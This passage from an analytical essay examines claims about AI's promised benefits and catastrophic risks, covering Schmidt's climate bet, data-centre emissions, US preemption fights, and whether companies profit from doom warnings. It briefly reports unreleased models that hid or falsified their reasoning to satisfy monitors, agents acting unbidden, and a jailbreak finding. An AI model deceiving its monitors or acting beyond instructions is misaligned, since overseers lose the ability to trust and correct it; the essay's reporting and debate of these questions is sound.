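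## Promised benefits as a reason to accept costs now

People can also use hopeful claims about advanced AI to justify accepting harm today. The best-known example concerns climate change. In October 2024 an interviewer at an American think tank asked Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, whether the world could meet AI's energy demand and still reach its climate goals. ITPro's *‘We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway’* reports that Schmidt said the world would miss the goals anyway "because we're not organized to do it". He accepted that AI's energy needs would be a problem, but said he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

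A few weeks earlier, Sam Altman had published "The Intelligence Age", an essay in which he promised "massive prosperity", according to Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024). PC Gamer quotes his list of coming triumphs, which includes "fixing the climate" and discovering all of physics. Altman added that the story would not be entirely positive, and that people owed it to themselves to work out how to handle the risks. Someone could agree with all of that and still want limits on AI's emissions, but Schmidt used the promised benefits as an argument against limits.

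### The argument in premises

Schmidt made his remark in passing and did not set out an argument. To reach his conclusion he would need something like this:

1. Very capable AI will arrive soon enough to matter for the climate.
2. It could find a solution to climate change.
3. The world lacks the knowledge to solve the problem, not the political will.
4. The likely gain outweighs the harm that building AI is certain to do.
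5. Limits on AI would forfeit the gain.

Schmidt's remark also suggests that AI's emissions matter less because the world will miss its climate goals anyway. He is probably right about the most ambitious goal, 1.5°C. The International Energy Agency's latest outlook, which Evans (2026) reports in *IEA*, an article for Carbon Brief, puts the world on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century. Getting back to 1.5°C by 2100 is still possible, but only after decades of higher temperatures, peaking at 1.7°C. Further emissions would still do harm after a missed target, because 2.6°C of warming would do more damage than 2.4°C.

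### Whether AI could find a solution in time

Altman's record on energy forecasts is poor. In January 2025 he said that Helion, a company he chaired and had invested in, would make nuclear fusion work within a few years (Fortune, 2025). His earlier predictions of this kind had not come true. This is a reason to ask him for evidence, but we can infer little from it about AI, which has advanced much faster than fusion.

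*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter, describes a dilemma for anyone who counts on a superintelligence to fix the climate. A machine with every possible kind of intelligence might solve any solvable problem, but nobody knows how to build one, and it might need so much computing power and time that its answers would come too late. A more limited machine is more likely, but its designers could unknowingly leave out an ability that the problem requires.

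The chapter is less convincing on what current methods can do. It argues that people have no good reason to assume that a system's fluency in language will turn into scientific creativity. Results from 2026 count against this:

- **Mathematics.** In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of them over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt.
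- **Protein design.** In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins, some of which showed signs of binding to their targets in laboratory tests. About 11 per cent of the designs did so, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026).
- **Hurricane forecasting.** Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026).

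These results also make part of the scientist and author Gary Marcus's reply to Schmidt out of date. In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, Marcus objected that companies had promised breakthroughs in physics, medicine and batteries, and that none had materialised. AI has since made real discoveries, although a protein that binds to its target is only an early step towards a medicine.

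None of the three successes is much like stopping climate change, though. OpenAI's model made no reported progress on roughly nine in ten of the problems it tried, and 89 per cent of the proteins didn't bind, but these failures hardly matter because mathematicians and biologists can keep what works and discard the rest. Governments can't try many climate policies on the same planet and keep only the best. The third success, a better hurricane forecast, gives people another day to leave but doesn't weaken the storm.

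Marcus also objected that Schmidt had lumped different kinds of AI together. He argued that large language models use most of the power, while specialised systems are more likely to help with the climate. The evidence since then is mixed. Google DeepMind's hurricane model is a specialised system, which fits his view. The protein designs came from general-purpose models, though specialised ones helped supply sequences and choose candidates.

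### Whether the world lacks knowledge or will

Schmidt's own explanation undermines his bet. If countries will miss their climate goals because they are badly organised, they might not follow even the better advice a cleverer machine could give them.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* makes a similar argument about hunger, poverty and pollution as well as climate change. These problems persist partly because solving them would require many governments, companies and people to stop acting in their own short-term interest. A solution would need to work, be morally acceptable to everyone, and fit within limits of time and money. Such a solution may not exist, in which case no amount of intelligence could find it.

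The demand that everyone accept the solution is too strict. Countries have banned leaded petrol and closed coal plants despite many objections. New knowledge can also make cooperation less necessary. If a clean technology is cheaper or more secure than the alternative, people will adopt it out of self-interest. Evans gives the example of the November 2026 UN climate talks in Turkey, which failed to adopt an electrification target. Many countries are electrifying anyway to protect themselves from the energy shock caused by the Hormuz crisis, and global carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025.

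The best way to repair Schmidt's argument is to suppose that AI could discover a battery or a way of making steel that was cheaper than using fossil fuels, so that it wouldn't have to persuade 200 governments. But electric cars and solar panels were already spreading before AI could do much research, so even then the argument doesn't show that superintelligence is necessary.

People already know how AI could save energy, but they aren't putting that knowledge to use. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from April 2026, estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, or 3 per cent of the world's final energy consumption, if users overcome the barriers to adopting them. Energy companies told the agency that the biggest barrier was a shortage of digital skills. Fragmented data was another, and open-data policies cover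 only 10 per cent of the world's electricity consumption. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* notes that companies are building data centres much faster than the energy sector is adopting these tools.

Donovan (2025) points out in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* that science needs new observations as well as reasoning. An AI can't deduce the thickness of an ice sheet that nobody has measured, for example. Donovan adds that cutting budgets for instruments in the hope of a superintelligence would deprive that superintelligence of data, though he exaggerates when he says it would need "perfect knowledge" of the world.

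### How large the certain harm is

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before. The IEA expects them to use about 950 in 2030, or roughly 3 per cent of world demand. Consumption by AI-focused data centres grew 50 per cent in 2025. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold each year, but people are turning to tasks such as making videos and running agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

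The companies' own figures show the same growth. Google used 37 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024 and 34 per cent more water, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Axios puts the rise in its greenhouse gas emissions at 18 per cent. Holmberg (2026), in *Google, Amazon emissions rise sharply, driven by AI boom*, puts it at 16 per cent and gives longer-term comparisons:

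| Company | Emissions in 2025 (million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) | Change since 2019 | Climate pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 18.8 | +82% | Halve 2019 emissions by 2030 |
| Amazon | 80.85 | +58% | Net zero by 2040 |

AI isn't responsible for all of this, since Amazon also runs a huge delivery network. Most of Google's increase comes from its supply chain, which includes the manufacture of chips and servers, rather than from the electricity its data centres use. PPC Land reports that Google's supply-chain emissions rose by 25 per cent, while those from its operations fell by 2 per cent.

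The IEA expects emissions associated with data centres to double to about 350 million tonnes a year by 2035, or 2 per cent of the electricity sector's emissions. If that figure covers only electricity, as the comparison suggests, the total will be higher once factories and construction are included.

Even so, 350 million tonnes is only about 1 per cent of the roughly 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that the world's energy use emits each year. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* therefore goes much too far when it warns that trying to build a superintelligence could cause human extinction through climate change. Climate change could be catastrophic, but AI contributes little to it. The effects are more serious for people living near data centres. The IEA thinks data centres can raise local electricity prices where supply is tight, though better planning could prevent this.

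The possible savings are also large compared with the energy that AI uses. Data centres may use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or about 3.4 exajoules, which is roughly a quarter of the 13 exajoules that existing uses of AI could save in 2035. This comparison favours AI, because the savings are only a possibility and power stations burn more energy than they deliver as electricity. Still, a defender can argue that AI could be good for the climate without invoking superintelligence.

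Google makes this kind of argument. It estimates that nine of its products, including efficient routes in Google Maps and Nest thermostats, helped others avoid 41 million tonnes of emissions in 2025. According to theheartoftech's *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*, the company describes this as about three times its own emissions. If its emissions were 18.8 million tonnes, the ratio is only about 2.2, so Google may be counting its emissions differently. The estimate depends on guesses about how people would otherwise have driven and heated their homes, and Google acknowledges that nobody has independently verified the data.

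The bet is also expensive. According to the IEA, the largest technology companies' capital spending exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and five of them now invest more than the world invests in oil and gas production. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to about $740 billion in total in 2026, based on company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). Not all of this money is taken from the climate, because shareholders who didn't fund data centres would probably not have funded wind farms instead.

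### What limits would cost

Schmidt contrasts betting on AI with constraining it, but governments have many options between unlimited growth and a halt. They could require new data centres to run on clean power, or make companies disclose their energy use. Marcus suggests moving money from chatbots to specialised AI for the climate. To compare any of these with Schmidt's bet, we need to know how much the limit would reduce the chance of a breakthrough. The bet avoids more emissions on average if

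(*p* − *q*) × *G* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance of a breakthrough without the limit, *q* is the chance with it, *G* is the amount of emissions that a breakthrough would prevent, and *C* is the amount that the limit itself would prevent.

Suppose a breakthrough would prevent 50 billion tonnes of emissions and a clean-power rule would prevent one billion. The rule is worth having if it lowers the chance of a breakthrough by less than two percentage points. If it lowers the chance from 30 to 29 per cent, the expected loss is half a billion tonnes, which is less than the rule prevents. If it lowers the chance to 25 per cent, the expected loss is 2.5 billion tonnes and Schmidt is right. To support his conclusion, he would need to show that the rule greatly lowers the chance that AI will solve the problem, not just that this chance is high, and he gave no argument for this.

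Google's figures suggest that growth and some restraint can go together. Google's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* presents the fall in operational emissions as an achievement in a year of record growth in its electricity demand. Axios adds that the company signed agreements for a record 12 gigawatts of clean energy. But a strict rule, such as a ban on on-site gas generators, would delay some projects unless grid connections became faster. Developers in the United States are turning to these generators because connecting to the grid takes so long, and the IEA thinks that 15 to 27 gigawatts of them could be powering data centres by 2030.

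The strongest case for Schmidt's side comes from medicine. If AI helps researchers find a treatment that would save 200,000 lives a year, a rule that delays it by six months would result in 100,000 more deaths. The people who would die are ill now or soon will be, so the argument doesn't depend on giving weight to the distant future. Their deaths are also easy to overlook, because no one can identify a cure that would have existed under a different law. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested that AI could help cure all diseases within five to ten years, a claim that Hanna and Bender (2025) report critically in *The Myth of AGI*. Even someone who considers that timetable absurd might accept that AI will bring some treatments forward by a year or two.

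However, delay causes deaths only if it affects the slowest step. Suppose AI could identify a promising drug in March, but hospitals have no room for a trial until December. A rule that postpones the discovery until September would then cause no deaths. A government might save more patients by funding trial sites than by relaxing rules on data centres. The argument also applies only to limits that slow medical research, so it doesn't apply to a law against discriminatory hiring software.

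The same reasoning applies to science more generally. If better forecasts help people escape hurricanes, more people may die in a year without them. Those deaths are as real as the harm from emissions, and defenders can fairly insist that critics count both.

### Promises that need superintelligence

Many promises about AI do not depend on superintelligence at all, which makes them easier to defend.

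| Promise | What it would take | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower energy use | Existing tools, skilled staff and shared data | Documented uses, but slow adoption |
| Earlier hurricane warnings | Specialised AI and weather observations | Forecasters already use it |
| Faster discovery of medicines | Useful AI, laboratories and clinical trials | Promising early results |
| An end to all disease within ten years | AI far beyond today's, and much faster trials | None for the timetable |
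| A fix for the climate despite weak political will | A cheap technology that spreads by itself, which may or may not need superintelligence | None that AI will find one in time |

An advocate who cites hurricane forecasts to argue for an unlimited race to superintelligence is using evidence for one promise to support another. The forecasts justify paying for more forecasting models, but they don't show that a system thousands of times larger would be worth its emissions. Critics can make the opposite mistake by treating a failed prediction about superintelligence as proof that AI has no use in medicine or energy.

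The more ambitious promises bring their own risks. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* argues that a machine able to solve problems that defeat humans would need the freedom to set goals and decide how to pursue them. The same freedom would let it choose goals that are bad for people. Software that finds a shorter route for a delivery van doesn't need this freedom.

### Permits, public money and state laws

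Governments have already accepted some costs for the sake of AI. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, points to two federal decisions from April 2025. The Department of Energy identified 16 federal sites where companies could build data centres quickly, and President Trump signed an order to increase coal mining that cited AI's demand for electricity. The institute argues that taxpayers also subsidise the industry through public investment and higher energy bills.

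It is harder to show that promises about superintelligence caused these decisions. When Trump announced Stargate, a private plan for AI data centres, at the White House in January 2025, the investor Masayoshi Son said at the event that superintelligence would solve problems people had never imagined solving. Hanna and Bender conclude that such promises motivated the project. The promises may well have helped attract investors, but the AI Now Institute's own account of federal policy gives more weight to economic growth, national security and competition with China, none of which requires a superintelligence.

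Donovan expects that if superintelligence doesn't arrive on time, the United States will already have swapped clean energy for a dirtier grid, taken money from education and dismantled its climate monitoring. He doesn't show that hopes for superintelligence caused these changes, and Evans' account of electrification shows that the world as a whole is not abandoning clean energy. But his point about timing is sound, because a gas plant built for a data centre can run for decades whether or not the AI it powers ever helps the climate.

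Hanna and Bender also link promises of AGI to a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 as part of Trump's budget bill. Tene estimates in *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* that the ban would have stopped more than 1,000 bills in state legislatures. Altman and the investor Marc Andreessen supported the ban. Bellan (2025) reports in *US Senate removes controversial ‘AI moratorium’ from budget bill* that they and other executives said it would prevent a patchwork of state rules that could stifle innovation.

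News From The States reported that the proposal lost support over the following weeks, even after senators changed it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, adopting an amendment by the Republican Marsha Blackburn (Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025)).

Its supporters in Congress tried again in November 2025, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a shorter and less partisan proposal from June 2026. That proposal led to the FRONTIER Act, which would limit new state rules on AI developers in three areas,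 including audits and incident reports, but leave general laws and rules for users of AI in place. One of the act's two sponsors now wants to let states keep rules that are more protective than the federal ones.

By 29 November 2026, the main federal attempts to override state AI laws had still come from the executive branch rather than a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But states can weaken their laws without a federal ban. In May, after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC said this removed many important safety and testing requirements.

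The argument about a patchwork of rules doesn't depend on superintelligence, because a company that sells hiring software in 50 states may face extra costs however intelligent the software is. Anyone who expects superintelligence within ten years has an additional reason to oppose a ten-year ban, because it would have stopped states from making rules just as the technology became most powerful, without adding federal ones.

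## Warnings of catastrophe and the interests of AI companies

Promises about AI can help companies argue against limits on their business, and critics say predictions of disaster help them too. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, points out in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are often the ones trying to build it. He calls this "politics masked as predictions".

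### The charge

According to O'Sullivan, warnings of catastrophe bring AI companies money, authority and freedom from regulation. Investors may overlook a lack of steady profits if they think a company is building humanity's last invention, and he thinks this helps explain why Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI. If the invention might also end civilisation, the few people who understand it start to seem like the obvious people to oversee it. Meanwhile, public debate moves away from people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose movements are tracked by software. O'Sullivan also finds it convenient for the companies that forecasts keep putting AGI five to 20 years away, because that is soon enough to justify spending now but far enough off to delay accountability.

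He credits Bostrom with organising incoherent fears about superintelligence into a rigorous framework, and accepts that abstract thinking about control later helped more practical discussions of safety. His complaint is about how companies and politicians used these ideas.

O'Sullivan's evidence about motives is weaker. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within the week. O'Sullivan concludes that the company's talk of saving humanity was really about profit. The episode shows that a large investor could defeat the board. But the board's stated complaint was about Altman's honesty, so the episode is weak evidence about why he had warned of extinction.

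### The contrast with tobacco

Kayser-Bril (2026) makes a similar charge in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. He begins in December 1953, when executives of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York because they feared that new scientific findings would lead to restrictions on smoking. They decided to call for more research rather than attack the findings directly, so that the evidence never seemed strong enough to justify regulation. Other industries copied them.

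Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies fill the debate with dangers that nobody has observed, which makes documented ones such as discrimination and deepfakes look small. He adds that even the nuclear industry, whose reactors really can cause catastrophes, always played down the danger.

He takes this contrast as a sign of cunning, but it could equally be a sign of sincerity. If frightening the public were good for business, the nuclear industry would probably have tried it, and it never did. AI companies may have discovered a new tactic, or some of their founders may have believed the warning before they had anything to sell. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

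Lawsuits in the 1990s forced tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents, which showed that executives had known that smoking was harmful while questioning this in public. Nobody has published comparable documents showing that the heads of AI companies privately think extinction is absurd. Kayser-Bril suggests that AI executives may have met secretly in the spring of 2023, but thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked.

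Some of his history is oversimplified. He says that American and European policy documents from before 2023, including ones from 2016 and 2021, never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. But a White House report of October 2016 described a scenario in which machines escape control and humans die out, though it advised that such concerns should have little effect on current policy. He also says that Elon Musk used the same strategy in 2013 by promoting the "hyperloop", a theoretical system of passenger capsules, to stop a high-speed railway in California. Construction of the railway began in 2015 anyway.

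Kayser-Bril's argument is stronger when he compares words with actions. He notes that none of the executives who signed the 2023 pause letter paused. This is a fair reason to doubt Musk, who launched the AI company xAI that year, but not the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who never signed the letter.

### "Wishful worries"

The historian David Brock coined the phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have, compared with the real suffering of the present. Bareis and colleagues used the phrase for scenarios of AI escaping human control. A company whose chatbot invents court cases might prefer to discuss whether the chatbot will outwit humanity, because that worry assumes the product is highly capable. Vice applies to AI a related term, "criti-hype", from Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech. It means criticism that accepts a seller's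 exaggerated claims but calls the result terrible instead of wonderful.

These terms help identify a suspicious pattern, but they don't show that a worry is unfounded. A knife maker who warns customers that a blade is sharp is also advertising it, but the blade may still be sharp. The phrase "wishful worries" also fits some warnings better than others. A company might well enjoy worrying that its product will be good enough to replace workers in every job. It is less obvious why a company would enjoy the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a model had attacked a real software project, since the finding came from a government body and embarrassed the model's maker.

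### Three claims that need different evidence

The charge combines a claim about effects, a claim about motives and a claim about truth.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Companies benefit from warning of catastrophe. | More money, more influence or lighter rules than they would have had without the warnings |
| They warn because they benefit. | Internal records, or warnings that change whenever the company's interests do |
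| The warnings are therefore unreliable. | Tests of AI systems, and flaws in the arguments about what more capable systems would do |

Some evidence supports the claim that companies benefit from the warnings. Kayser-Bril notes that when Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction in September 2023, she praised the American industry's voluntary rules a few seconds later. But the companies may not owe their influence to the warnings. Altman and the head of Anthropic joined world leaders for a photograph at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, but so did Nick Clegg of Meta, who had spent months playing down the danger, and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which criticises the industry. Meta has also invested heavily in AI without warning investors that the technology might cause human extinction. However, advertising pays for much of that investment, so Meta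 had less need to impress outsiders than OpenAI did.

Motives are harder to establish. Hogg (2023), in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*, reports a dispute about them between two computer scientists. Andrew Ng thought many large companies "would find it convenient" not to compete with freely available models, which strict rules might restrict. Geoffrey Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. His departure is good evidence that he wasn't protecting Google's profits, but it isn't evidence about Altman's motives, and Ng, who had taught Altman, said he couldn't read his mind.

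Both men may also be wrong to look for a motive in the people giving the warnings, because commercial interests can affect which warnings the public hears even if nobody lies. Suppose ten researchers start companies, and the five who believe that AI will soon be overwhelmingly powerful raise the most money because investors like ambition. A few years later, many of the industry's leaders will be sincere believers who also profit from their belief.

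### What a speaker's interest justifies

AI companies' warnings of catastrophe can be true even if the companies issue them for their own benefit. A smoke alarm seller may tell a landlord that a building is a fire risk purely to make a sale, but the actual risk depends on the building's wiring.

The seller's interest does change how much the landlord should learn from the warning alone. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new AI model is dangerous. An expert with nothing to gain would warn about 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If she issues a warning, the probability that the model is dangerous rises to

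(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 47 per cent.

A company that profits from fear might issue warnings about 90 per cent of dangerous models and 60 per cent of safe ones. By the same calculation, a warning should then raise the listener's estimate of the danger from 10 per cent to only 14 per cent. If the company would issue the warning whatever the facts, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent. Self-interest can therefore make a warning worthless as evidence, but a warning should lower the estimate only if companies warn more often about safe models than about dangerous ones.

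The listener should therefore look for evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word, and give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interests. The listener should also judge the company's proposed remedy separately, because a true warning can come with a self-serving rule. If safety tests cost $20 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend a thousandth of that on them, while a rival with $40 million would spend half. Someone who suspects that the large company wants to keep rivals out could still accept the warning and ask the government to pay for the tests.

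### The June export controls

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for stricter regulation of his own industry. He proposed that independent experts test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block models that posed unacceptable risks. He rejected the view, popular in the industry, that AI merely needs "better marketing". Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance or of using fear to sell its products.

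Two days later the US government used a different power, export controls, against his company. It ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Lawfare notes that the United States had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review.

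This doesn't fit the claim that warnings bring companies lighter rules, at least for frontier models. The Center for American Progress concludes that the order turned a voluntary system for checking new models into something close to compulsory licensing. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Yann LeCun, a former head of AI research at Meta, blamed the restrictions on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering." If he is right, Anthropic lost access to its own market for more than two weeks because of the warnings.

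There are other explanations for the export controls, though. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports an official's claim that the company had damaged the government's trust by the way it handled weaknesses in Fable 5. The R Street Institute points to an earlier feud. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the government use them for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the feud caused the export controls, the episode is weak evidence about the effects of warning people. Whatever the cause, the harm to Anthropic doesn't prove that its warnings were sincere, because they could have been a self-interested strategy that failed.

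The order also does not weaken the part of the charge about present harms, since it did nothing for job applicants or warehouse workers. The blocking power that Amodei proposed wouldn't help them either, because he limits it to the four dangers. He does ask for wage insurance, a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, and limits on the government's use of bulk personal data bought from companies. But he calls public hostility to data centres "largely a symbol or outlet" for wider economic worries. People who live beside a data centre might see this as the change of subject that O'Sullivan describes.

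However, Amodei and O'Sullivan hold similar views on testing new models. O'Sullivan also suggests that developers could be required to demonstrate a system's safety before releasing it, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. He would add public ownership of computing resources and a say for workers, neither of which Amodei's essay proposes.

### The September lawsuit

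On 12 September Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that the companies had illegally agreed to restrain competition, which would make the subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

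A joint slowdown could be profitable even with the cost of a lawsuit, so the lawsuit may not be evidence against the charge. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year on training new models, mainly to keep up with each other. A company that stopped alone would lose customers, but if both stopped, each would keep its customers and save $10 billion. The lawsuit quotes a July statement in which senior employees described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. That statement is consistent both with sincere concern about a dangerous race and with companies wanting an excuse to stop competing.

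The terms of a slowdown would help to tell these explanations apart. Agreed limits that outsiders can check, with the savings spent on safety, would be hard to explain as a plan to raise profits. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) describes one step of that kind. Amodei had also asked the government to mediate talks between companies, or at least give them a narrow exemption from competition law. Altman said the companies needn't wait for an exemption. O'Sullivan's complaint about concentrated authority would apply more to a private agreement without an exemption or an outside check than to one that a regulator supervised.

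It is consistent to doubt AI companies' motives and still accept their warning, as the plaintiffs' lawyer, Nick Rowley, does. He said AI "could kill us all" if companies controlled its safety through self-serving agreements.

Interests also help explain opposition to the slowdown. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wants AI development to go as fast as possible, and his company sells the chips it uses. President Trump asked why the companies would call for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Critics can therefore distrust the companies because regulation would help them or because it would ruin them. Either suspicion is a reason to look more closely, but both can't be true of the same rule.

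### The November report on unreleased models

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be sold safely. Some of those models had hidden their reasoning or given a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders expect to find a solution, while others think the companies should stop training new models.

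This partly contradicts the charge. If the warnings were only a message for investors and politicians, employees would have little reason to repeat them in private or to accuse their own executives. Some told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. These employees distrust the executives because they think the risk is real, which supports O'Sullivan's low opinion of the companies but contradicts his view of the danger.

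The report can't show how common these fears are, because two dozen people are a small part of the workforce of two large companies, and those who talk to reporters may be unusually worried. Employees also have financial interests. A story about models too powerful to release could make a company's technology seem more valuable, though it could also alarm investors who expect to earn money from selling that technology. Outside tests of the unreleased models would be better evidence of whether they are dangerous than inferences about the employees' motives.

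One proposed solution fits the charge that warnings of catastrophe serve AI companies' interests. Mills reports that some people want the most capable systems to stay inside the companies, which would sell products based on them for science or business. That would give a few executives sole control of the most powerful AI in the name of safety. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

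### When companies call a risk speculative

Warnings of catastrophe do not help every AI company, or they would all issue them. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a language model that anyone could download. Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, told the BBC that many warnings about extinction concerned models that "don't currently exist" and that Meta's own models were in many ways "quite stupid" (*Talk of AI dangers has 'run ahead of the technology'*, The Independent).

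That November, before the Bletchley summit, he compared fears about AI to the earlier "moral panic" over video games, radio and the bicycle. He also said that speculative, futuristic predictions mustn't crowd out "proximate challenges", such as the use of AI in the next year's elections. According to The Independent, he thought it made more sense to regulate uses of AI than the technology itself. Such rules would put more of the burden on a business that used Llama and less on Meta, which made it.

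Clegg's argument is almost exactly O'Sullivan's distraction argument, but it has a different purpose. O'Sullivan wants more control over AI companies, while Clegg was warning governments not to regulate too soon. A speaker's interest isn't enough to refute the argument, because the same argument would then fail when Clegg made it and succeed when O'Sullivan did. Its soundness depends on whether talk of catastrophe takes attention from other problems.

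Clegg's remark about Llama 2 was also accurate, since the model was far from acting on its own. But the limits of one year's models were a poor reason to delay rules for later ones. By 2026, agents from several companies were carrying out long tasks unaided, and some had caused trouble without being told to.

Companies still use the tobacco industry's method when it suits them. Kayser-Bril notes that in a March 2026 court case over whether social media is addictive, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products. Anthropic also played down a danger when the government restricted its models in June. It understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company called the finding narrow and the weaknesses it had exposed minor, and said that the same standard would stop the public release of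 all new frontier models.

Two days earlier Amodei had called the evidence of AI's risks "undeniable". One can consistently want strict tests and think a particular finding is trivial. But Anthropic had a lot to lose from the order, so its reassurance deserves as much skepticism as a warning it would profit from. The company also said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could find the same weaknesses without a jailbreak. Independent testers could check that by giving those models the same code.

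## Whether talk of catastrophe reduces public concern about present harms

Nick Clegg and James O'Sullivan want opposite policies on AI, but both say that talk of catastrophe takes attention away from more immediate problems. If they are right, this is a case of crowding out, in which one concern reduces the attention, legislation or money that another receives.

### What would have happened without the warnings

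Crowding out is a causal claim, so a comparison of public concern before and after a warning can't establish it. Suppose newspapers printed 100 articles a month about biased algorithms before the pause letter of March 2023 and 150 a month after it. ChatGPT had made editors keen on all kinds of AI stories, and without the letter they might have printed 180. The letter would then have crowded out 30 articles a month, even though coverage grew. If they would have printed only 120 without the letter, it would have added 30 a month.

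A topic's share of coverage can also mislead, because it can fall while the number of articles rises. If articles about bias go from 20 out of 100 AI stories to 30 out of 300, their share halves from 20 to 10 per cent.

Crowding out can also happen at one level and not at another.

| Level | What is limited | What crowding out would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Personal concern | How much people can worry about or keep in mind | People who hear warnings of extinction care less about fraud or discrimination. |
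| News coverage | Space and reporters' time | Editors drop stories about present harms to run stories about extinction. |
| Law | Time in parliament and political will | A minister shelves a bill on hiring software to work on one about frontier AI. |
| Money | Budgets of governments and foundations | A foundation ends a grant for testing facial recognition and funds research on loss of control. |
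| Careers | People with the right skills | A graduate who would have investigated biased software studies superintelligence instead. |

Some of these limits are much tighter than others. A voter can worry about deepfakes and extinction at the same time, but a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon can hold only one hearing. Nordmann's complaint about scarce ethical concern was mainly about professional ethicists' time, which is more like the committee's time than the voter's capacity for worry.

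### The argument from limited attention

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* summarises the editorial's two reasons. The first is that predictions of doom encourage countries to race to develop AI, which brings investment to technology companies and weakens calls to regulate them. The second is that these predictions let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

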